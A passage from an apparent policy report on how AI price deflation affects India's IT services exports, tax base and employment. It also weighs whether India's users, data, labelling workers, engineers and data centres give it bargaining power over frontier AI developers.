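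Dhruvaraj (2026) reports that many clients now reopen IT services contracts before they expire because AI has reduced the time and staff that the work needs (*AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*).

Some of the price cut would have happened without AI. The Japanese bank Nomura estimates that clients now save 25 to 40 percent, compared with the 15 to 25 percent they typically saved at renewal before AI, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). If a client would have got 20 percent off before AI and now gets 30, only ten percentage points of the discount are due to AI.

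Nomura expects lower prices to take 3 to 4 percent off the industry's revenue in the year to March 2027. It thinks the drag could start to ease within two or three quarters, because much of the business has already had one round of price cuts. The Indian broker Systematix thinks the pressure may increase before new demand makes up for it, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). Existing contracts give some support to Systematix's view, because some may commit companies to much lower prices in later years. The head of Tech Mahindra said that some rivals were guaranteeing prices on the assumption of productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years.

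### How much more work India would have to sell

Suppose a unit of work earned India 100 before AI. With AI, the price falls to 70, and the exporter pays 5 of that to a foreign model provider, leaving 65 in India. To earn 100 again, India has to sell 100 ÷ 65 = 1.54 units, or about 54 percent more work. If the model were free, India would still have to sell 43 percent more. Most of the loss comes from the lower price, and a model built in India would not recover that part.

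Export statistics do not deduct model fees, so they can overstate growth in India's income. In the example, 54 percent more work brings gross exports to 1.54 × 70, or nearly 108. The official figure would show growth of almost 8 percent although India's net income had not risen.

Whether 54 percent is a lot depends on how quickly the price falls.

| Years until the price reaches 70 and the fee reaches 5 | Extra work needed each year |
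| --- | --- |
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 15.4% |
| 5 | 9.0% |
| 10 | 4.4% |

Nobody publishes the volume of work that India exports, but revenue and prices give a rough idea of it. If prices fell by 3.5 percent a year, the middle of Nomura's range, they would fall by 30 percent in about ten years, so India would need 4.4 percent more work each year. Export revenue grew by 8.2 percent. With prices down 3.5 percent, that implies about 12 percent more work, well above the 4.4 percent needed. The revenue and price figures cover different years, but later data look similar. India's services exports of all kinds grew by 13.7 percent in August 2026 and 7.2 percent in September, according to webindia123's *India's services exports rise 7.2% to USD 39.3 billion in September* (2026).

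If prices fell by the same amount in only three years, India would need 15.4 percent more work each year, and the amount of work has probably not been growing that fast.

The largest companies have less room to absorb falling prices. TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by 1 to 3 percent in April to June 2026, according to Ishwarbharath and colleagues, which implies 5 to 7 percent more work at the same rate of price decline. TCS's revenue for the following quarter was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026). Among mid-sized companies, Persistent grew by 16 percent and Coforge by a third. Some of that growth came from winning contracts from larger Indian rivals, which does not increase national exports.

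New AI projects could make up the difference. TCS's AI revenue is running at $3.1 billion a year, just over 10 percent of its total (Business Standard, *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown*, 2026). But across the industry, AI revenue may be replacing older work (Business Today, *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms*, 2026).

Infosys's published figures allow a rough check. In July to September, AI accounted for 10.5 percent of its $5.145 billion revenue, and AI revenue rose 29 percent from the previous quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nifty AI Catalysts Fell 3.79% in October 2026* (2026). That is an increase of about $120 million. Total revenue rose 1.2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), or about $60 million. Revenue from everything else must therefore have fallen by about $60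 million, so roughly half of the increase in AI revenue only replaced what Infosys lost elsewhere. These figures cover one quarter at one company, and companies choose what to count as AI.

### Hiring, layoffs and share prices in 2026

Export income could recover even if jobs do not. If AI cuts the hours in each unit of work by 40 percent, India needs 67 percent more work to keep everyone employed. The 54 percent increase in work that restores export income would still leave total hours about 8 percent lower than before.

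Leaving aside TCS's layoffs in 2025, India's five largest IT companies added about as many employees between April and September 2026 as in the same months of 2025, or fewer. They added 16,055 in 2026, compared with 3,097 in 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026), but the 2025 figure was low because of the layoffs. Ishwarbharath and colleagues put those cuts at more than 12,000 and Business Standard at nearly 20,000, perhaps because the larger number includes people who left and whom TCS did not replace. Without the cuts, the five companies would have added about 15,000 to 23,000 people in 2025.

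The mix of workers being hired is also changing, which the averages don't show. The staffing company TeamLease Digital told Business Standard that layoffs exceed replacement hiring among people with five to twelve years' experience in application maintenance, manual software testing and computer systems support. Hiring in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16 percent a year, while IT hiring as a whole has fallen by 3 percent. New graduates made up 60 to 65 percent of the staff added by the five companies, so the companies are still hiring at entry level. V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, expects fewer entry-level openings because the companies "no longer need basic coding".

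The World Bank's October 2025 *South Asia Development Update* found a similar pattern across the region. After the release of ChatGPT, online job listings in the occupations that AI can most easily replace fell by about 20 percent relative to other occupations. The study covers only jobs advertised online, which are mostly in cities and offices, and most South Asians work in jobs that aren't advertised there.

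Investors' expectations for Indian IT companies have swung sharply. At mid-year the companies' shares were heading for their worst performance in 18 years, according to Business Today's *IT stocks set for worst performance in 18 years* (2026). By late August the ten companies in the Nifty IT index had lost $73 billion in value and the index was down by a fifth for the year. The index then rose by 18 percent in October alone, though the companies' business changed far less that month. Share prices are in any case a poor guide to national income, because they reflect expected profits, which an IT company can protect by employing fewer Indians.

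### The Philippines as a more exposed case

The Philippines depends more on this kind of export than India does. Its industry association, IBPAP, put revenue at about $40 billion and employment at about 1.9 million in 2025. That revenue is about 8 percent of the country's output. If net income per unit fell by 35 percent and no new work arrived, the Philippines would lose nearly 3 percent of its output and India about 2 percent.

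Philippine companies mostly answer calls and messages for foreign businesses, while India earns far more from software and engineering. Customer service was one of the first jobs in which economists measured the effect of generative AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and new and less skilled agents improved much more.

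The assistant made beginners nearly as good as experienced staff, which could help Filipino agents win work from more expensive countries. But a client with a fixed number of complaints needs fewer agents, and newer models can handle many calls without an agent. IMF economists estimated in 2025 that AI could substantially affect more than a third of Philippine jobs. They thought it would probably help the worker in about 60 percent of those jobs, which leaves about 14 percent of the workforce at greater risk of replacement.

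### Why India cannot easily tax the profit

When an Indian company pays for a foreign model, the developer's profit on the sale is mostly taxable outside India. Under most tax treaties, including India's treaty with the United States, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as a fixed office or an agent who concludes its contracts. A developer can serve millions of Indians from servers abroad without having a permanent establishment in India. Indian law has a wider test, which a company can meet by having 300,000 Indian users, but the treaties override it.

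A foreign AI developer's local office may add little to India's tax revenue. Anthropic has one in Bengaluru. In a common arrangement, the local company provides only marketing and support, and the foreign parent pays the local company's costs plus a margin. If the office costs 1 billion rupees a year to run and the margin is 15 percent, India taxes a profit of 150 million rupees, however much Indians pay for the model. India has also tried to tax payments for foreign technology as royalties or technical fees. In May 2025 the Delhi High Court rejected that approach for Amazon's cloud services, and a developer selling access to a model could argue much as Amazon did.

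India's equalisation levy taxed sales, which avoided the question of where a profit arises. From 2016 India charged 6 percent on payments to foreign companies for online advertising, and from 2020 it charged 2 percent on most other online sales by foreign companies. The levy could have raised money even from a developer that made a loss. But suppliers could pass it on to their Indian customers, and the United States threatened tariffs after finding in 2021 that the 2 percent charge discriminated against American companies. India ended that charge in August 2024 and the advertising charge in April 2025. In its best year, the levy raised only about 40 billion rupees, or roughly $500 million.

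India does tax the use of foreign AI. An Indian who subscribes to a foreign chatbot pays 18 percent goods and services tax. Businesses can usually claim this back, so the tax falls mainly on consumers, and it does not apply to the developer's profit.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that leads work on international tax, proposed letting the countries where customers live tax part of the profit. Its plan covered companies with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 percent, and would have reallocated a quarter of the profit above that margin. A hypothetical developer with €100 billion in sales and €30 billion in profit would have €20 billion above the margin, of which €5 billion would be reallocated. If India accounted for 4 percent of sales, it could tax €200 million, which would raise €70 million at its 35 percent rate for foreign companies. If the developer made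 no profit because it spent all its revenue on chips and data centres, India would get nothing.

Negotiators published a treaty text in October 2023 but missed their mid-2024 deadline for signing it. The treaty cannot take effect in practice without the United States, where most of the companies are based. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force there unless Congress acted.

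Developing countries have put more hope in the UN, where each country has one vote. Its members began negotiating a tax convention in 2025, and one of the first two protocols will deal with income from cross-border services. The United States withdrew from the talks at the start. The other governments aim to send a final text to the General Assembly in late 2027.

A strong services protocol could cost India money. If every country could tax its residents' payments for foreign services at 5 percent, India's customers would withhold about $11 billion a year from their payments for its software exports. India would gain overall only if its residents' purchases of foreign services exceeded those exports. In 2025 US Senator Bernie Moreno proposed a harsher measure, a 25 percent tax on American companies' payments for outsourced work. India would gain most from a rule that covered automated services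 such as AI models and excluded work by people, but the United States would have the opposite interest.

### What AI rules and tax rules could each change

Of the 35 that India loses on each unit of work in the example, 30 goes to the foreign client and 5 to the model provider. Suppose the provider makes a 30 percent profit on its fee and Indian wages were originally 60 of the 100.

| Effect on each unit of work | Amount | Main cause |
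| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower price for the client | 30 | AI saves hours, and exporters compete for the work |
| Fee to the foreign model provider | 5 | India imports the model |
| Tax that India could collect on the provider's profit | About 0.5 | Tax rules favour the developer's home country |
| Indian income tax lost on wages | About 2.4 | The work takes 40 percent fewer hours |
| Cost of 19 days without any model, if it happens | Up to 3.4 | No rule guarantees access |

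The fourth row assumes that employees pay an average of 10 percent in income tax and that those who lose their jobs do not find new ones. The last row assumes that the exporter can do no work without a model, so it is an upper limit.

Missing tax rules cost India about half a unit out of 35. An ideal tax treaty would be worth having, but it would replace only about a fifth of the income tax that India loses when engineers work fewer hours. The lack of a rule on access costs India money only in years when a host country stops supply, but in those years it can cost more than the missing tax rules do. Clients would demand lower prices even if a perfect international safety body tested every model, because a model's safety doesn't affect how many hours of work it saves.

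Governance of frontier models could still affect the price indirectly by changing how quickly models improve. In the example, spreading the same price fall over ten years instead of three lowers the extra work India needs each year from 15.4 percent to 4.4 percent. The SAFE AI Act, the American discussion draft that would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, might therefore give Indian workers more time, although it is meant to address catastrophic risks.

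The United Nations panel uses "governance" more broadly, to include investment in skills, infrastructure and labour-market institutions. The panel warns that without that investment, AI could widen inequality, displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital. India can retrain software testers or improve unemployment insurance without a treaty.

### Studies that predict divergence

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) makes a theoretical case that AI could leave poorer countries worse off. These countries have mostly grown by selling things that use a lot of labour. If AI saves labour, the price of those exports falls relative to the price of imports, so the same work buys fewer imports. AI also tends to produce a few dominant companies, whose profits go mainly to the countries where they are based. Both effects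 appear in the unit of work above. The paper does not estimate how large the losses would be or how soon they would come.

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti et al., 2025), a study by IMF economists, models a world economy in which countries differ in how many jobs AI affects, how well prepared they are, and how easily they can get the technology. In the model, advanced economies gain more than twice as much output as low-income countries. Better preparation and access narrow the gap but do not close it. Much of this result follows from the assumptions. A country of farmers and street traders gains little because AI affects few of its jobs, and it loses few jobs for the same reason. India's economy combines work of this kind with sectors where AI affects many jobs.

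An IMF staff note of January 2026 found that about one in ten online job advertisements in advanced economies asked for at least one new skill, compared with about one in twenty in emerging economies. Many of these skills were in information technology. This suggests that employers in richer countries are changing their work faster, though online advertisements miss most jobs in poorer countries.

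The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (December 2025) synthesises background papers and existing data on Asia and the Pacific, so its figures are projections. It estimates that AI could add about 2 percentage points to the region's annual growth and nearly $1 trillion to the output of South-East Asian economies over a decade. It still projects wider gaps between countries, because those with electricity, internet access, skills and capable governments will receive most of the gain. As in the IMF model, poorer countries could grow richer while falling further behind. Women's jobs are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's.

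### Cheap AI on farms, in clinics and in schools

The argument that AI could help poorer countries catch up rests on services that poor people hardly have. In an Indian village with no specialist doctor, a fairly good AI tool may be worth more than an excellent one in Boston. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* calls such tools "small AI", meaning cheap, task-specific programs that run on ordinary phones. Rich countries built their clinics and schools over a century, and the hope is that cheap AI could provide part of the same service much sooner.

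A study in Nairobi provides some of the best evidence on AI in health care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics, and OpenAI tested a tool that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. In almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment, according to doctors who reviewed the records. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries. OpenAI helped write the study. It also supplied the model, so the clinics improved their care but became dependent on an American developer.

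In schools, results depend heavily on how pupils use the model. World Bank researchers ran a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria's Edo State in 2024, in which pupils practised English with a chatbot while teachers guided them. Pupils who won a place by lottery scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who lost, a large gain for such a short programme. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the teachers. In Türkiye, Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots for mathematics with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils. Those with an ordinary chatbot did better than the control group in practice sessions but 17 percent worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

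Farming matters most for India because it employs more than 40 percent of the country's workers. In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. An earlier randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana suggests why this could help. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted about a fifth less land, which saved them seed and labour in a poor season. The trial's forecast did not use the new AI models, so the result shows the value of a good forecast but not how much AI improves forecasts.

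The possible gain in farming is large enough to matter compared with the losses in software. A price fall of 3.5 percent costs India's software exporters about $8 billion a year. Indian farms produce roughly $650 billion a year, so a 1.2 percent increase in the value of their output would offset that loss. But the increase would mostly be in rupees, while software exports earn the dollars India uses to buy oil, chips and access to AI models. The gain would also go mainly to farmers, and better monsoon forecasts would not help software testers who lose their jobs.

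## Weighing customers, data and talent as bargaining strength

India could recover some of these losses if frontier developers needed it enough to accept its terms. Pankaj Saran's foreword to the paper by Waslekar and colleagues bases India's claim on the customers, data and talent that it supplies. Whether any of these gives India bargaining strength depends on three questions:

1. How much would the developer lose if the supply stopped?
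2. How easily could it find the same thing elsewhere?
3. Can the Indian government withhold the supply, and what would that cost Indians?

The amount a company would lose by leaving India limits what India can ask of it. A company that would lose $200 million a year might spend $5 million on safety tests in Indian languages, but it would not delay a new model for India's sake if the delay cost it $2 billion.

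### Many users and little revenue

India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, said in November 2026 that the number had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). He gave neither total, but OpenAI (2026) had counted more than 100 million in February. If there were about 100 million in January, there are about 200 million now. Much of the public information about these users, including OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), comes from the company an Indian negotiator would be facing.

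Bank of America estimated that Google's Gemini had about 105 million monthly users in India in late 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the company's annualized revenue in India had doubled in four months (Reuters' *Anthropic's revenue run-rate doubled in India in 4 months, says CEO Amodei* (2026)). Three days later, the company's India head said it had taken six months, according to Rediff's *Anthropic's Scores Big On India Revenue* (2026). Neither report gives an amount, and revenue can double quickly when it starts low.

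India accounted for 16 percent of the world's downloads of generative AI apps in 2025 but less than 1 percent of in-app spending, according to Sensor Tower figures in Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). An Indian download therefore brought in at most about a nineteenth as much as a download elsewhere. The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*, also using Sensor Tower data, puts India's share of downloads at about 20 percent, which would make the gap wider. In-app spending excludes business contracts and subscriptions bought on the web, so India's share of all AI revenue could be higher.

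Many Indians have also been using paid plans for free. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 for less than $5 a month, then gave a free year to Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025. Google gave customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network, 18 months of a paid Gemini plan. OpenAI's first free years ended in the same week that Singh announced India's new rank, so many of the users he counted had not yet needed to decide whether to pay. Singh called turning users into subscribers a challenge.

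An earlier offer suggests that some of these users will pay. In July 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity offered a free year of its $200 plan to the 360 million customers of Airtel, another mobile network. After the offer ended, downloads fell sharply but revenue rose, according to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026).

Users who never subscribe can still bring in money from advertising. Gupta (2026) reports in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* that OpenAI decided in August to show advertisements to Indians on its free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, ChatGPT advertising earns about $1 billion a year at its current rate, and the service has more than 1 billion weekly users. That is about $1 per user each year. At that rate, 200 million Indians would bring in about $200 million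 a year, though Indian advertising is cheaper and OpenAI does not show advertisements to everyone.

A country with more users can matter less to a developer if those users bring in less revenue. Suppose a developer has 200 million users in India, of whom 2 percent pay $4 a month, and 180 million in the United States, of whom 8 percent pay $20. The developer would earn $16 million a month from India and $288 million, 18 times as much, from the United States.

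How much India would lose from a ban depends on what its users could switch to. If the government blocked only this developer and users moved to a rival almost as good, each might lose the equivalent of 10 cents a month, or $20 million in total. That is close to the developer's loss, so the developer might believe the threat. If India blocked every foreign model and left users with a much weaker substitute, each might lose $2 a month, or $400 million in total. India can therefore threaten a single company much more credibly than the whole American industry.

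Rapid growth elsewhere also makes losing India less damaging to an AI company. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). India accounts for 5.8 percent of Claude.ai's use and probably a smaller share of Anthropic's revenue. Even if its share of revenue were also 5.8 percent, growth at that rate would replace the lost revenue in about eight days. The company warned investors that such growth would not last, but if its revenue only doubled each year, replacing the loss would still take only about a month.

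The Indian government can cut foreign companies off from Indian consumers. In June 2020, after a deadly clash with Chinese troops on the border, it banned TikTok, which had about 200 million users in India. Many of those users moved to similar services from Google and Meta, so they lost little from the ban.

Business customers pay more, but the government would find it harder to withhold them. If it stopped Tata Consultancy Services from using Claude, the company's foreign clients could hire a competitor that still had it. The government can withhold its own purchases more easily, and these may become valuable if ministries start to use AI on a large scale.

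The United States government ordered the cut in access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so a company could not have kept the model available in India, however much it wanted to keep its customers there. The government itself lost no subscription revenue. India would have needed to threaten something that the government valued, or that American companies valued enough to lobby for.

### Conversations, text and speech

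Access to Indian conversations is one reason for the free plans. Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* reports that AI companies hope to use the data to adapt their models to regional languages and to earn more from Indian users later. OpenAI is already building Hindi voices, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). Recordings of everyday speech in Patna, for example, would help it build them.

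India has much less of the text that developers train on than its population suggests. Waslekar and colleagues credit it with about a fifth of the world's data, but such estimates typically count everything people generate, including video and payment records. Hindi makes up only about 0.2 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that developers use for training. Scarcity makes each new hour of Hindi speech more valuable to companies that want Hindi-speaking customers, but developers built the most advanced models with very little of it.

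India's data and its customers are largely the same source of bargaining strength. If India withheld its users' conversations, ChatGPT would get worse mainly at serving Indians, which would hardly matter to a company that had already decided to leave India.

Developers can also get much of this data elsewhere. Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Urdu all have millions of speakers outside India. Indian researchers publish data too. In 2024 AI4Bharat, a group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, released more than 7,000 hours of speech in 22 Indian languages for anyone to use. The release was good for Indian start-ups, which could not have paid for the recordings, but it left the government with less data to sell.

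The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does give the government legal power over conversations, because it lets the government restrict transfers of personal data to countries it names. If it named the United States, a chatbot that ran only on American servers would have to stop serving Indians or move its processing to India. Some developers have begun to offer local processing. 杨 reports that Indian customers can use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, with processing done in India. A ban on transfers would then keep the conversations in India but leave OpenAI in control of the model.

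### The proposal for a compulsory copyright licence

India's commerce ministry has proposed charging developers for published work. In December 2025 a committee under its industry department recommended a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any lawfully obtained copyrighted work, and writers, musicians and publishers could not refuse. In return, companies that sold the resulting models would pay a share of their revenue to a new body, which would pass the money to rights holders. A government-appointed committee would set the rate.

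The payments could be large because the committee wanted to base them on worldwide revenue. At a hypothetical rate of 0.5 percent, Anthropic alone would have owed about $82 million for the first half of 2026, equivalent to about $160 million a year. India's levy on foreign digital companies raised $500 million in total in its best year.

Nasscom, which had a seat on the committee, formally dissented. It wanted the law to permit training without payment and let rights holders opt out, and it warned that a compulsory fee would amount to a tax on innovation. The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, many of them American, also asked for an exception for training. Indian start-ups would owe the fee too, and they are less able to afford it than OpenAI. Some creators objected because they would lose the right to refuse the use of their work for training.

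The department took comments until February 2026. Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act before any developer owed anything. Meanwhile, courts are dealing with the existing law. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for training on its articles, and OpenAI replied that Indian courts had no jurisdiction because it had trained its models elsewhere.

A compulsory licence replaces the power to withhold Indian works with a right to payment. That is probably a sensible trade, since developers have already copied much of the material and no Indian law can remove it from a trained model. But India could collect the fee only from companies that wanted to keep selling there, so the licence would still depend on India's customers. The United States could also threaten tariffs over a royalty on worldwide revenue, as it did over the digital levy.

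### Paid labelling work

Indians also help to train AI models by hand. Data labellers draw boxes around cars in photographs, transcribe speech, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Nasscom estimated that this work employed about 70,000 people in India in 2020 and earned $250 million, mostly from American clients. It thought the workforce could reach a million by 2030.

Pay for data labelling is low. In 2019 The New York Times reported that a worker at the labelling company iMerit in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar earned $150 to $200 a month while bringing in $800 to $1,000 of revenue. In 2023 Time found that Kenyans who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Karya, an Indian non-profit that collects speech in local languages, paid about $5 an hour at that time, far above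 the Indian minimum wage.

Field studies describe labellers as having little control over their work. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 Indian labellers, along with industry experts and engineers, for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022). They found that clients and managers decided how the work was done, and that many labellers hoped the job would lead to a career in AI, which it did not. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues observed two outsourcing centres in India for *Making Data Work Count* (2024). Managers there counted almost everything, including tasks, minutes and errors, even where the right label was a matter of judgement.

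Developers can move data-labelling work more easily than they can replace customers. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped operating in Kenya at short notice, and its Kenyan workers lost their income. Developers can also use fewer labellers by having one model score another's answers against written principles, or by using a program to check whether code runs. They still pay well for doctors, lawyers and senior programmers who can correct a frontier model. India has many of these professionals, but so do richer countries.

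A wage floor would therefore be a more realistic aim than a boycott. By iMerit's figures, doubling workers' pay would raise the client's price by about a fifth if the employer passed on the whole cost. Some clients would leave, but fewer would if Kenya and the Philippines adopted similar rules.

### Why the government cannot withhold talent

Two of the eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper introducing the transformer, the design behind almost all frontier models, took their first degrees in India but were by then working for Google in the United States. Their careers were typical. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that among researchers with papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022, only about a fifth of those educated in India were working there, up from almost none in 2019.

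Frontier developers would lose a great deal if all their Indian staff left, and training replacements would take years. On the first two questions, then, talent is much stronger than consumers or data. It fails on the third because Indian engineers in San Francisco work for their employers, not the Indian government, and many have become American citizens or hope to.

Stopping the next generation from leaving would be illegal as well as unpopular. The Indian Supreme Court held in 1967 that the right to travel abroad is part of the personal liberty the constitution protects, and India is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives everyone the right to leave any country. The Soviet Union tried a milder method in 1972, when it charged educated emigrants for their degrees, but it soon stopped enforcing the charge under American pressure. India also earns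 from emigration, since Indians abroad sent home about $135 billion in the year to March 2025.

The United States has made it harder for its own companies to hire Indians. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new H-1B applications for workers outside the country. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled foreign employees, and about 70 percent of H-1B visas go to Indians. The administration also changed the visa lottery to favour higher-paid applicants. The US government is therefore unlikely to give way if India threatens to keep its engineers at home.

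These changes probably affect frontier developers less than other employers. A company that pays a researcher several hundred thousand dollars a year can afford the $100,000 fee, and the new lottery gives researchers at that salary better odds. An ordinary software company is more likely to leave the job in India.

Developers can also hire Indians in India. Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office in February 2026, and Google has had researchers in the city since 2019. OpenAI has an office in New Delhi and plans to open others in Bengaluru and Mumbai, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃反超美国，登顶全球最大用户市场* (2026). These offices give Indian officials a local contact and engineers a reason to stay. But closing one would mainly hurt its Indian staff, and the company could offer the best of them jobs in Singapore or London.

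The government can still use salaries, computing power and interesting work to compete for researchers. That might build an Indian industry over ten years, but it would not help a minister in a dispute with OpenAI next month.

### The market card

Eleven days after the order against Anthropic, Yadav (2026) argued in *The fable lesson* that India should respond by playing its "AI market card". Yadav, who teaches at a business school in Mumbai, thinks India would waste money trying to match the best American models because it lacks the computing power and the chip industry. He would rely instead on the size of India's market, and cites a report that 41 percent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26 percent in China and 19 percent in the United States. India is also the second-largest contributor to AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. He writes that no global AI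 company can ignore such a market, and that this mutual need gives India bargaining power.

Companies have changed their products for India. OpenAI cut its price, and Singh says it is concentrating on Hindi, regional languages and cheap Android phones. It also plans features linked to UPI payments. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally*, reports that the company is providing more than 100,000 licences to Indian colleges and other institutions. Students who learn to work with ChatGPT may pay for it later, so OpenAI would lose more than its current Indian revenue if it left.

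All these concessions also help OpenAI sell more, so they do not show that India could win something a developer would rather not give, such as early access for its safety institute. Yadav expects market size to increasingly decide who gets "a fair seat at the table" when governments restrict models, but it did not help India in June, when American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

Yadav's practical advice is better than his claim about power. He recommends using models from several companies and countries while continuing to build cheap Indian tools for farming, health and education. Both steps would make a threat to leave any one developer more believable. He quotes Saket Dandotia, the founder of an Indian start-up, who said diversification "buys time" but not independence.

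### The 2023 case for India and Singapore

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, made a broader case before India had most of these users. They argued that countries such as India and Singapore could affect whether advanced AI causes a global catastrophe, and gave four reasons:

- Companies might train dangerous models in data centres on these countries' territory.
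- Developers might continue to need their workers to rate models' answers.
- Local engineers could turn an open-weight model into a more dangerous one.
- These countries have often influenced how governments write and use international rules.

The first reason has strengthened because Tata Consultancy Services is building data centres with OpenAI as the first customer, starting at 100 megawatts and possibly growing to 1 gigawatt. The full site could hold one of today's largest training runs, although OpenAI may use it only to serve customers. The second has weakened as developers have automated more of the rating.

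Talent gives India a responsibility more than a bargaining advantage. If an engineer in Hyderabad removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, only Indian police could easily stop him, so other governments would want India's help. India could ask for something in return, such as warnings about dangerous models. But it could hardly threaten to let such engineers carry on, since their first victims might be Indian.

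Abungu and colleagues support the last reason with the history of patents on medicines. Developing countries, including India, argued that public health should come before patents, and in 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) declared that WTO patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting health. But the WTO works by consensus, so the other members needed India's agreement. In 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents and other protections on Covid-19 products, and after 20 months they got a much narrower decision on vaccines. Frontier AI has no comparable body that India could join or whose decisions it could block.

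The paper also considers that developing countries might come to see very capable AI as essential to their development and use their influence against safety rules, as some have opposed limits on carbon emissions for similar reasons. The emphasis on access at the New Delhi summit makes this a real possibility.

### Leicht's supply-chain strategy

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, doubts that buyers will keep their present advantage. In *The Delhi Gap*, he describes how governments at the New Delhi summit felt comfortable turning down American offers because companies were competing for their business. He expects this to change as firms find profitable uses for AI agents, which need a lot of computing power, and developers end up with more customers than they can serve. A company short of computing power could earn more by writing software for a bank in New York than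 by answering free questions from Lucknow, so its Indian users would become a burden.

Leicht therefore advises countries to gain leverage in some other part of the supply chain and trade it for access to frontier models and a share of the profits. This leverage can come from supplying what developers need to build AI or what their customers need to use it. He warns governments not to sell such assets too early, since a factory or dataset may be worth far more once AI is central to the economy. His argument assumes that countries will need frontier models and cannot build them. If cheaper models are good enough for most work, India will need less access to frontier models and have less reason to acquire this leverage.

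Leicht's strategy suits some countries better than others. The Netherlands already has leverage through ASML, and he names South Korea, Japan and Canada as places to start. India has only potential sources of leverage, and they would be weaker.

| Possible hold | What developers would lose | How easily they could replace it | Whether the government could withhold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres serving only Indians | Their Indian sales | They would have no need to | Yes, but Indians would lose the service |
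| Data centres serving other countries | Capacity that earns money abroad | With difficulty, over a year or more | Yes, through permits and electricity |
| IT companies that install AI for foreign clients | Help in reaching large customers | Fairly easily, through other consultancies | Hardly, without ruining its own exporters |
| Rare-earth metals for electronics | Very little at present | Other countries mine far more | Yes, a state company does most of the mining |

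Data centres that serve other countries are the most promising source of bargaining strength. In October 2025 Google announced that it would invest $15 billion over five years in an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. If the site also served customers in Tokyo and Dubai, India could threaten to interrupt business that both the company and Washington cared about. Hosting the servers would not in itself keep a model available to Indians under another order like the one in June, because an American company would still have to switch it off for Indian users, wherever the servers were.

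A host government's bargaining power over a data centre is weak until the centre is built. A company choosing between Visakhapatnam and a site in Malaysia can ask for cheap land and low taxes, and India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 for serving customers worldwide from Indian data centres. Once the company has spent billions on a site it cannot move, the government has the stronger position. The economist Raymond Vernon described this reversal in mining and oil in 1971 and called it the "obsolescing bargain".

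Developers know about this risk and will ask for legal protection before they build. In return, India could ask for a share of the data centre's computing power to be reserved for Indian hospitals and banks during a shortage. It would have to put this in the first contract, because a government that changes the terms after construction may not attract a second data centre.

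## Using national law and testing on foreign developers

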